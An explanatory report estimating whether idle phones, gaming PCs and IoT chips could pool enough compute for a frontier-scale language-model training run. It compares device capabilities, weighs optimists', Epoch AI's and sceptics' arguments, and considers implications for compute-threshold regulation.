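# Could a large AI training run be assembled from idle consumer devices and IoT chips?

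## How training compute is counted, and what a frontier run needs

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To set these numbers during training, a computer runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this for weeks or months. Companies train these models in data centres, where tens of thousands of specialised chips sit close together and exchange results over very fast cables.

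Ordinary people also own a great many chips, in gaming PCs, phones, TV boxes and connected appliances (the "internet of things", or IoT), and these sit idle for much of the day. Volunteers have lent such machines to science for years, most famously to the protein-simulation project Folding@home, and a few companies already train modest language models over the internet on contributed hardware. Whether such a pool could train a very large model matters to governments as well as hobbyists. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing used for AI, points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume that the largest runs stay in a few big, visible sites.

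Most of the disagreement is about quantities, so it helps to know how people count them.

### One training step

Text enters the model as tokens, fragments of words a few letters long. The model consists of layers, sometimes more than a hundred, each made up mostly of matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. In the forward pass, the computer turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by the matrices of one layer after another. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. The computer then compares those probabilities with the real text to calculate an error, called the loss.

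The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimizer (usually Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients) then changes every weight by a small amount. Doing all of this for one batch of text is called a training step. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps on batches of about 63 million tokens each. The steps have to run one after another because each starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

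Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for training on phones and laptops, and counts the operations in three sizes of Llama, Meta's family of open models. All other operations made up about 0.7% of the total in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.3% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The share shrinks with size because doubling a layer's width quadruples the matrix work per token but only doubles the work of normalising and rescaling the numbers between multiplications.

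A chip's usefulness for training depends on how fast it multiplies matrices and whether its memory can keep up. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. That is about 670 operations per number moved at a width of 1,000, but only 20 at a width of 30, where the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Spreading a model over very many small devices requires cutting its matrices into small pieces, which leaves each device with few operations per number moved.

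### The rule: six times parameters times tokens

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Both numbers are huge, so they are usually written in scientific notation, where 5e26 means a 5 followed by 26 zeros.

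The total follows from what happens to a single weight. Take a matrix W with m rows and n columns, so mn weights.

- In the forward pass a token arrives as a list x of n numbers, and the computer works out Wx. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2mn FLOP.
- In the backward pass an error signal g of m numbers arrives from the layer above. Multiplying it by W turned on its side passes the signal down to the layer below, at a cost of another 2mn.
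- The computer also multiplies g by x to get the gradient of each weight, and adds the result to the running total for the batch. That is 2mn again.

This is why the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass. Altogether each weight costs six operations per token, and for a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens the compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6e22 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

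The rule is an approximation. It leaves out the step that compares tokens with each other, which involves no weights and grows with the length of the text, and the optimizer's arithmetic, which is tiny. It can also greatly overestimate the compute for mixture-of-experts models if every parameter is counted, because each token passes through only some of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct count is about 3.3e24 FLOP, and using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure about 18 times as large.

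The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 is the common starting point for splitting a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. Epoch AI uses it in the form of 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the compute.

### What has to fit in memory

A slow machine can finish a large computation given enough time, but the whole model has to fit in the available memory while it trains. A model also takes up far more memory in training than in use. Xue and colleagues put the training state, which consists of the weights, gradients and optimizer values, at 16 bytes per parameter. Typically, 2 bytes are for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages.

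At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes up 208 GB for a 13-billion-parameter Llama and about 10.7 TB for a 671-billion-parameter model. Mixture-of-experts designs don't reduce this, since every expert needs its own state whether or not the current token uses it.

Training also needs memory for intermediate results, because the backward pass uses the outputs that each layer produced in the forward pass. This memory grows with the amount of text processed at once. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Xue and colleagues count about 1.4 TB of intermediate results with a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, several times the model's training state. A developer can reduce this by processing the batch in smaller portions, or by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them, which requires extra arithmetic. The training state, at 16 bytes per parameter, is much harder to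 shrink.

### Splitting the work between machines

No single chip has 10.7 TB of its own memory or is fast enough to do a large run alone, so these runs use thousands of chips. The standard ways of dividing the work differ mainly in how often the machines must exchange data.

In data parallelism, every worker holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and trains on its own share of the batch. A worker can be a single machine or a group of machines that hold one replica between them. Workers combine their gradients only once per step, before the update, but each exchange is about as large as the model. Low-communication methods let replicas train alone for many steps between exchanges, which matters a great deal on home connections.

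Pipeline parallelism gives each worker a few of the model's layers. Each worker passes its intermediate results to the next, and in the backward pass the gradients travel the other way. If the whole batch goes through at once, only one worker is busy at a time, so engineers split it into micro-batches and send them through in a stream. Every micro-batch creates traffic at every boundary between workers.

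Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across several workers. Each worker computes part of the same multiplication, and they have to merge the parts after every one or two multiplications. Epoch AI's model of the process has four such exchanges per layer in each step, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model with 120 layers needs about 480, one after another. Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert parallelism, in which different workers hold different experts and each token goes to the experts that process it.

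Real training runs combine these types of parallelism, and multiplying the factors gives the number of processors. Falcon-180B, an open model, was trained with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 graphics processors (GPUs).

Where each kind of parallelism is used depends on the speed of the connections. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the internet-training company Pluralis Research, describes the usual layout. Tensor parallelism stays inside one machine, where Nvidia's NVLink connections carry hundreds of gigabytes per second. Pipeline parallelism runs between machines at tens of gigabytes per second, and data parallelism is used for the rest. The internet links that Pluralis works with carry hundreds of megabits, or tens of megabytes, per second. They are roughly a thousand times slower than the links between machines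 in a data centre and ten thousand times slower than those inside one machine.

Of the ways to split training across small devices, the one that fits into a phone's memory needs the most frequent communication. Xue and colleagues calculated how much memory each device needs to train a 13-billion-parameter Llama under different splits. Each device needs 128 GB with data parallelism over 128 devices, and 48 GB with pipeline parallelism over 32 devices. Combining the two over about 4,000 devices reduces this to 3 GB, still six times what they say a phone app can normally use. The requirement falls to between 64 MB and 1 GB only when they add tensor parallelism, over more than 8,000 devices.

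Conventional training also requires every machine to finish its part of a step before the next step can begin, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. Interruptions are common even in a well-run data centre. Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Avraham and colleagues. Meta could restart from a saved copy on hardware it controlled.

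### How much the largest models have used

Developers rarely publish the compute used to train their leading models, so most figures are outside estimates of varying quality. When the parameter and token counts are public, the 6ND rule is enough to estimate compute. Epoch AI gets 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B this way and grades the estimate as high-precision.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2.1e25 FLOP, based on what it knows of the hardware and the length of the run. Reported chip numbers allow a rough check. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* repeats the report that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12e14 FLOP/s, so the cluster could have done about 6.4e25 FLOP in 95 days at peak speed. The estimate therefore implies that the cluster achieved about a third of its peak (author's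 arithmetic), which is typical for training.

Epoch AI has published no FLOP figure for GPT-5, only a ranking that puts it below GPT-4.5. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it argues that OpenAI focused on post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, and applied it to a smaller base model. The comparison covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. GPT-4.5's compute is therefore an upper limit for GPT-5's, but the evidence on GPT-4.5 conflicts. Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4e25 FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. Yet in a note to the GPT-5 essay, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which would suggest considerably more compute. The evidence seems to support only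 a broad range for GPT-5, from several times 1e25 to a few times 1e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5e26 FLOP, and calls it the largest known training run. The estimate for its predecessor, Grok 3, is 4.6e26 FLOP. Despite the extra compute, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer.

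There seems to be no published estimate of training compute for the closed models of 2026 that discloses its inputs. Informal guesses go a little above 1e27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest data centre, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, but gives no figure for any single 2026 run.

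### The reference run

A fixed target makes it possible to compare very different devices. Here the target is a run of 5e26 FLOP in 100 days, the estimated size of Grok 4. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the pool of chips has to deliver

5e26 ÷ 8.64e6 ≈ 5.8e19 FLOP/s

without a break. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that serves as the common unit, has a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, close enough to 1e15. No run achieves the peak. The fraction that it does achieve is its utilisation, and at 40% an H100 delivers about 4e14 FLOP/s. The reference run therefore needs about 146,000 of them (author's arithmetic, like the rest of this calculation).

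Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. Over 100 days that is only 102,500 chips, which would have had to run at about 57% utilisation, a rather high rate, to reach 5e26 FLOP. At 40% the same chip-hours yield 3.5e26, so the true figure might well be a third lower than 5e26, and Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are vague. A difference of a third would not matter to any of the comparisons below. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million.

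Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the resulting model would have about 2 trillion parameters and train on about 41 trillion tokens. Its training state would take up 33 TB. With batches as large as DeepSeek-V3's, training would take about 650,000 steps, which leaves 13 seconds for each. A conventional run has to do both the arithmetic and all the communication for a step in that time. Most frontier models are mixtures of experts, so these numbers would differ, and there would probably be more parameters to store.

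The target is moderate by 2026 standards. Colossus 2 could complete the reference run in about ten days if the whole cluster were used at 40% utilisation. A pool of idle devices that completed 5e26 FLOP in 100 days would match the frontier of 2025. But a "large" run need not be at the frontier. At the same utilisation, a run the size of GPT-4's needs about 6,000 H100s for 100 days, and one the size of INTELLECT-1's needs 18 H100s for the same period.

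### What the devices offer

The table compares the H100 with the kinds of hardware people have at home. A microcontroller is a very small, cheap processor with its memory on the same chip, like the ones that run smart plugs and thermostats.

| Device | Peak floating-point speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Network link | Power | Devices per H100, by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (ESP32 class) | about 5e8 FLOP/s | about 0.5 MB | about 1 GB/s | Wi-Fi, a few MB/s at best | under 1 W | 2 million |
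| TV-box chip (four small Arm cores) | about 6e10 FLOP/s | 2–4 GB | about 10 GB/s | home connection | about 5 W | 17,000 |
| Phone | 5–7e12 FLOP/s | 8–12 GB, of which an app can use about 0.5 GB | about 50 GB/s | 10–100 MB/s down, 5–10 MB/s up | about 5 W | 140–200 |
| Laptop (Apple M3 Pro class) | up to 2.7e13 FLOP/s | 32–64 GB, of which often 10 GB or less is free | about 150 GB/s | as for the phone | about 40 W | 37 or more |
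| Gaming graphics card (RTX 4090 class) | about 1.6e14 FLOP/s | 24 GB | about 1,000 GB/s | home connection | 450 W | 6 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 1e15 FLOP/s | 80 GB | about 3,350 GB/s | hundreds of GB/s within a machine, tens between machines | 700 W | 1 |

The speeds, memory sizes and links of the phone and laptop come from Xue and colleagues, the H100's links from Avraham and colleagues, and its power from Epoch AI. The remaining entries are the author's round values for typical parts, not data-sheet figures, so they are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. To calculate speeds, the author assumed that the microcontroller has two 240 MHz cores that each finish one operation per cycle, and that the TV box has four 2 GHz cores that each finish eight.

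All the speeds are for floating-point arithmetic. Makers of phones and small AI chips tend to advertise TOPS, trillions of operations per second. These are usually 8-bit *integer* operations on a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built mainly to run finished models. Finished models run quite well with such coarse numbers, but training adds many tiny changes to each weight, and a change smaller than the gap between two neighbouring values is lost in rounding. Some data-centre chips train in 8 bits, but they use a floating-point format designed for the purpose. An NPU's TOPS figure is therefore a poor guide to training speed and should not be divided into 5.8e19.

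The phone and laptop rows may already overstate usable speed for this reason. Xue and colleagues count devices with "integrated GPUs/NPUs", and 2.7e13 FLOP/s for an M3 Pro looks more like the GPU and NPU combined than the GPU alone. If so, the speed available to ordinary training software is several times lower, and matching an H100 would take several times as many laptops.

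## Three answers to whether idle devices could do it

In theory, the world's phones and PCs could supply the reference run's 5.8e19 FLOP/s many times over. People disagree about how much of that computing power could be used to train a single model and whether anyone could gather enough devices.

### The dispute as a product

The compute that a pool of devices can put into a model is the product of four factors:

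training compute = number of devices × peak speed × usable share × time

The usable share is the fraction of the arithmetic the pool could theoretically do that goes into training. It depends on how many hours a day each device is on, connected and free, and on its utilisation during those hours. The share can be zero, because a device with too little memory for its part of the model contributes nothing, however fast it is.

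Gaming cards show how much this factor matters. If each card had a peak speed of 1.6e14 FLOP/s and ran day and night at 40% utilisation, the reference run would need about 900,000 cards. But an owner might lend a card for only eight hours a day, and utilisation over the internet is lower. In Pluralis's Agora project, Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards. They report processing 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP of pooled capacity, which is about 22% of peak at six operations per parameter per token. At 20% utilisation for eight hours a day, the usable share of a card's peak capacity drops to about 7%, and the reference run would need 5.4 million cards (author's arithmetic, apart from the 4.2 tokens).

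People who answer yes rely on the number of devices and expect engineers to keep raising the usable share. Epoch AI thinks the usable share can be high enough but doubts anyone will enlist enough hardware. Sceptics think the usable share of scattered machines is far too low to train a frontier model. People disagree about peak speed mainly for phones and smaller chips. They discuss time least, because most assume a run of a few months.

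### Yes: the hardware exists and its owners have already bought it

Pluralis has argued since 2024 that slow connections are an engineering problem. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) says conventional methods fail on internet links because engineers designed them for the fast cables of a data centre. Other researchers had already used a variant of pipeline parallelism to train a 1.3-billion-parameter language model over 200-megabit connections at roughly half the normal speed. Long is also less concerned about low utilisation than a data-centre owner would be. If people have bought the devices for other purposes, each card can spend most of its time waiting for data, as long as the whole swarm is fast enough.

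On memory, Long answers that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 GB and that engineers know how to split layers further. The 2 GB covers only the weights. With gradients and optimizer values, the same layer needs about 16 GB (author's arithmetic), which fits on a 24 GB gaming card but not on a phone.

The Agora run puts much of this programme into practice. Avraham and colleagues report that it compressed the traffic between pipeline stages about a hundredfold and reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralised H100 baseline.

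*GPT@home*, by Gensyn, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of training, makes a similar case and acknowledges the obstacles. Exchanging gradients for a model with just 1 billion parameters would take at least 16 seconds per step on a gigabit connection. Gensyn argues that newer methods communicate far less and tolerate failures, and that paying contributors can attract far more hardware than appealing to volunteers. Both companies cite Bitcoin mining as a precedent for such payments, although mining involves no floating-point arithmetic.

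The cost argument is that a pool of existing devices needs no new building, chips or cooling plant. Long puts cooling at about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses. Jake Brukhman, a crypto investor, claims in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that facilities and cooling are about half the total cost of ownership, whereas home devices "have already been paid for". Long doesn't think price is decisive, because if a swarm could assemble more compute than any company, it could train the best model, and heavy use of that model would repay an expensive training run.

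The Edinburgh-led group whose phone-training system appeared above adds an environmental argument. Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge*, point to 6.5 billion smartphones that sit idle at least 75% of the time. They trained a 125-million-parameter model for 100 steps on three devices:

| Device | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
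| Phone (Snapdragon 888) | 3,510 s | 9.75 Wh |
| Laptop (Apple M2 Pro) | 480 s | 2 Wh |
| Graphics processor (Nvidia A5000) | 250 s | 15.28 Wh |

The phone used about a third less energy than the A5000, and the laptop nearly 90% less. For a model ten times larger, the group estimates 27 Wh for four laptops, 98 Wh for fifteen phones and 152 Wh for one A5000, assuming every device can send and receive 10 MB per second.

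These savings probably would not carry over to a large run. The small test required about 6e14 FLOP, so the A5000 achieved only 2.5e12 FLOP/s, a few per cent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The phone achieved about 1.7e11 FLOP/s, roughly 3% of the peak speed in the table of devices above (author's arithmetic). The test therefore compares devices that were all working far below their capacity, while a data centre would keep its processors much busier.

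Xue and colleagues also calculate that moving work from data-centre processors to phones and laptops could cut carbon emissions by a factor of four to eight. Manufacturing and disposal account for over 80% of a phone's emissions, and these occur whether or not the phone is used for training. But in comparing devices, they assume an H100 performs 267 trillion FLOP/s, about a quarter of its peak speed for the matrix arithmetic used in training, so the real saving is probably much smaller.

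Most of these advocates also want to loosen the hold that a few companies have on AI. Long's stated goal is a publicly owned competitor to an "emerging oligopoly". Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, give academic reasons for the same goal. Outsiders can't easily examine or replicate models that companies develop privately, and many institutions have useful private data but not enough hardware to train on it. But they propose pooling underused processors at universities rather than household devices. They have tested models of up to about 1 billion parameters and consider the main engineering problems unsolved at their intended scale.

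Luo and colleagues work mostly at universities and have some public funding. Xue and colleagues are also mainly academics, with one co-author at Cisco. Pluralis and Gensyn are start-ups whose business depends on the answer being yes. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimate that the leading start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million, including $43 million for Gensyn and $7.6 million for Pluralis. The total is less than a third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Brukhman isn't a detached observer either, and Long thanks him for comments on a draft. Brukhman's article refers to "thousands" of processors in the Agora run, while Pluralis reports 330 contributor machines.

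### Feasible, but behind the frontier

Epoch AI has no such stake. In a December 2025 review drawing on more than 100 papers, it concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that the projects attempting it are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. It considers bandwidth a more serious obstacle than unreliable devices and untrustworthy participants, which create extra work but needn't stop a large run.

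Epoch AI is optimistic about bandwidth because INTELLECT-1 did little to save it. Prime Intellect let the replicas train alone for 100 steps at a time and sent updates in 8-bit numbers. Sending 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter of them, would in theory allow a model eight times larger and so about 64 times the compute. Sending data while the processors keep working might allow another fourfold increase in compute. Starting from INTELLECT-1's 6e22 FLOP, the two improvements together give about 1.5e25 FLOP, a thirtieth of the reference run (author's arithmetic). Reaching the frontier would require further techniques. Epoch AI expects some of the available ideas to fail but thinks there are enough of them to get there.

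Its outlook for gathering hardware is less optimistic. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, had an effective throughput of 9e17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, it estimates that the leading networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Training runs over the internet have grown faster than frontier runs, about 20-fold a year compared with fivefold, but catching up would take five and a half years even if both trends continued.

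The reference run needs about 64 times Templar's throughput (author's arithmetic), which is towards the lower end of the growth Epoch AI considers possible. Its forecast therefore seems compatible with an internet run of 5e26 FLOP before 2030, but companies would probably be training far larger models by then.

Epoch AI's forecast covers small data centres as well as individuals, and its estimate of the world's stock of AI compute, 15.7 million H100-equivalents, includes Nvidia, Google and Amazon AI chips but not phones or laptops. The forecast could therefore be right even if household devices such as gaming PCs played only a minor part.

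Kryś and colleagues likewise expect the largest companies to stay ahead. Those companies can also use any method that makes internet training more efficient, and they have more and better chips. Low-communication training changes where people can use compute but doesn't reduce how much they need.

### No: scattered chips waste too much

Data-centre builders answer mainly by building large campuses. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming that the developer Crusoe says it designed to grow to 10 gigawatts. Companies prefer large campuses because every long-distance link adds a point of failure and scattered sites complicate scheduling and recovery. A campus is also the safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any algorithm that scattered machines can, plus those that need constant communication.

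Even companies that spread training over several sites have little reason to use the public internet. Epoch AI describes an example with 23 data centres connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Each link carries 6 petabits per second, a hundred million times a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

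Ege Erdil, then an Epoch AI researcher, says in the newsletter Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible. Chips in a conventional run update each other several times a second, but every connection adds a delay, and signals in fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light.

This argument applies fully to phones, whose small memories make tensor parallelism unavoidable for a large model. Replicas that train alone for many steps avoid most of the delays, but each needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. The argument applies only partly to gaming cards, because each can hold one or a few layers and pass compressed results along. Agora showed that this works for a model with 8.6 billion parameters, which is still far short of 2 trillion.

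The sceptics' claim about cost is harder to assess. A gaming card uses about four times as much electricity per FLOP as an H100, according to the table of devices. But a company must also pay for its chips and buildings, while a pool of borrowed cards might cost little more than the electricity. At 40% utilisation, the reference run on gaming cards would use about 980 GWh, which would cost roughly $150 million at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, whereas Grok 4's training cost an estimated $490 million. If the cards always draw full power, the borrowed pool stops being cheaper once utilisation falls to about 12% (author's arithmetic, ignoring the rest of each PC and any payment beyond electricity). Agora's 22% is well above that. So home hardware isn't obviously more expensive per useful FLOP, and the sceptics have to show that utilisation would collapse in a much larger run, or that owners would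 demand much more than their electricity bill.

Like the sceptics, most businesses that want people's idle PCs seem to favour using them for inference, which means running a finished model, rather than for training. Separate machines can answer separate inference requests without communicating. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes firms pitching an "Airbnb for AI inference", whose profitability is unproven. TechSpot's *Nvidia's PAIR software turns idle home computers into a local AI cluster* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software for linking idle home computers is also for inference.

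Microsoft, a major data-centre builder, has also explored training on idle devices. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train on Their Idle PCs* describes a patent filing for a system to divide training into small tasks, send them to PCs with spare capacity and reward the owners with credits. But the tasks must be independent of each other, which is the condition sceptics set, and Microsoft has announced no product.

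Some of the work in training a frontier model meets that condition. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Separate machines can produce the attempts. In INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralised run of this kind, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. But the model had 32 billion parameters, so its weights alone take up 64 GB in 16-bit form, more than a gaming card can hold without heavier compression. Erdil himself warns that researchers don't yet understand this kind of training well.

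### Frontier runs, large runs and embedded chips

People who disagree about this are often answering different questions. One is whether idle devices could match the frontier, which would take 5e26 FLOP or more while companies keep adding chips. Another is whether they could train *some* large model, which is much easier, and most of the evidence from internet training concerns this second question. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet links, with benchmark results competitive with those of centrally trained models of similar size, such as LLaMA-2-70B. Even Transformer, in a sceptical article, calls a 10-billion-parameter internet run substantial.

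Brukhman blurs this distinction when he writes of independent contributors "training frontier-scale models". The Agora run, one of his two main examples, used about 2.6e22 FLOP, or 1/19,000 of the reference run (author's arithmetic). It is good evidence that strangers can train a useful model together on their gaming cards, but weak evidence about whether they could train one at frontier scale.

The optimists offer almost no support for using embedded chips. Long's example of a capable consumer device is an Apple M3 Max with 128 GB of memory, and Gensyn mentions Apple laptops and Nvidia gaming cards. Xue and colleagues restrict their proposal to connected devices with AI accelerators, such as recent phones and laptops. None of them proposes training a large model on thermostats or smart plugs, so their arguments for more powerful devices don't show that the internet of things could do the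 job.

### What regulators have at stake

Some AI laws use training compute as a rough sign of how capable a model is. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, which brings extra duties for its provider. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Both laws count operations wherever they take place, so they would treat a run on gaming PCs like any other.

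The table shows how much hardware would bring a 100-day run to each threshold (author's arithmetic).

| Run | Total FLOP | H100s at 40% utilisation | Gaming cards, all day at 40% | Gaming cards, 8 hours a day at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6e22 | 18 | 110 | 650 |
| EU threshold | 1e25 | 2,900 | 18,000 | 110,000 |
| California threshold | 1e26 | 29,000 | 180,000 | 1.1 million |
| Reference run | 5e26 | 146,000 | 900,000 | 5.4 million |

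The last two columns assume that utilisation stays the same as the pool grows, which nobody has shown for pools of this size. An internet run could still become legally significant long before it matched the frontier, because the EU threshold is a fiftieth of the reference run's compute.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats the usual explanation that compute is convenient for governments to regulate because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and few companies supply it. Training on consumer hardware would undermine much of this and make the rules harder to enforce. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold aren't dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training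 happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile".

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even if they spread it over many sites, and governments can track their chip purchases. This argument is convincing for companies with several data centres, but it doesn't apply to a pool of household devices, which would have millions of owners and need no new chips. Reassurance about household devices has to come from the technical and practical obstacles. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers scattered data-centre chips rather than household devices.

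A pool of home devices might also leave regulators without a clear developer to hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully peer-to-peer network would have nobody obvious to hold accountable and nobody who could shut it down. No training project had reached that stage when they wrote in 2025, and Agora hasn't either. Its contributors each held only one part of the model, but Pluralis ran the services that admitted their machines, monitored the run and saved its progress.

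## How much computing power sits in idle devices

A fleet's paper capacity is the number of devices multiplied by their peak speed. Its 24-hour average is lower because devices are sometimes busy or switched off. If that average is below 5.8e19 FLOP/s, the fleet can't finish the reference run in 100 days, even if it wastes no computing power.

Good counts of devices in use are scarce. Unless a source is named, the fleet sizes and typical speeds below are this report's own round-number assumptions, and the totals are its own calculations. Any one assumption could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the fleets differ from each other by much more than that, so their ranking is more reliable than the individual numbers.

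### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's December 2025 count of 15.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.6e22 FLOP/s, is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running, if a chip takes three months to install. It also implies that companies had bought about 12 million by the middle of 2025.

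Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that this compares all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all sold by the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million H100-equivalents by 2.6 gives about 31 million, or 3.1e22 FLOP/s, by mid-2026. This total is this report's extrapolation, not Epoch AI's figure.

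Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed in 8-bit operations, whereas the reference run uses 16-bit arithmetic. This makes little difference to the comparison, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed of both the H100 and its rivals. The number of chips sold is a bigger uncertainty, because chip companies don't consistently disclose it. For most of Epoch AI's estimates, the high end is about twice the low end. The database also counts chips on delivery, before they are switched on, and doesn't subtract chips that are later retired. It covers only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, so gaming cards shouldn't appear in it.

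At 40% utilisation, the reference run needs 146,000 H100s, about 0.5% of the mid-2026 stock. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But chip owners don't use all of their compute to train frontier models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half the world's total at that time. The rest went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, running open models and generating images.

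Epoch AI also thinks a significant fraction of the stock could be idle for long periods. Nobody seems to know how much, but a tenth would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, twenty times what the reference run needs. These chips would also be much easier to train on than anything in a home. Anyone seeking spare computing power for a large run might therefore do better to look in data centres first.

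Peak speed is an imperfect measure even for these chips. Li estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that peak capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have more and faster memory and are better linked to each other. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that when Epoch AI checked its method on a real model, one of Nvidia's newest chips achieved only about half the predicted throughput. Specifications should be even less reliable for phones and appliances than for chips designed for AI.

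### Microcontrollers and TV boxes

Pete Warden argues in *Doom, Dark Compute, and AI* that embedded devices hold a vast amount of unused computing capacity, which he calls "dark compute" after the unused fibre-optic cables left over from the dot-com boom. His economic explanation is convincing. Once a 32-bit microcontroller costs less than fifty cents, a manufacturer saves money by putting one into a fan or a fridge even if the job needs only simple control logic, because the chip is easy to program and well supported. Appliances therefore contain processors far more powerful than they need, and Warden guesses that these processors are idle 90% of the time.

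Warden then estimates the total. Arm, which designs the processors in most small devices, reports about 100 billion chips in its Cortex-M family for microcontrollers. Warden assumes that each is a cheap model running at 100 MHz and can do 1e8 integer operations per second. He arrives at 1e22 operations per second, more than twice his figure for all the world's active GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips).

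The total is a thousand times too high. Warden writes 100 billion as 1e14, but it is 1e11. The correct sum is

1e11 chips × 1e8 operations per second = 1e19 operations per second

which is about the speed of 10,000 H100s. For Warden's total to be right, the average microcontroller would have to do 1e11 operations per second, which is more than the four-core processor of a TV box can manage. With the correction, the chips have about a five-hundredth of the capacity of the GPUs and TPUs in his own comparison, and about a three-thousandth of the AI-chip stock of mid-2026.

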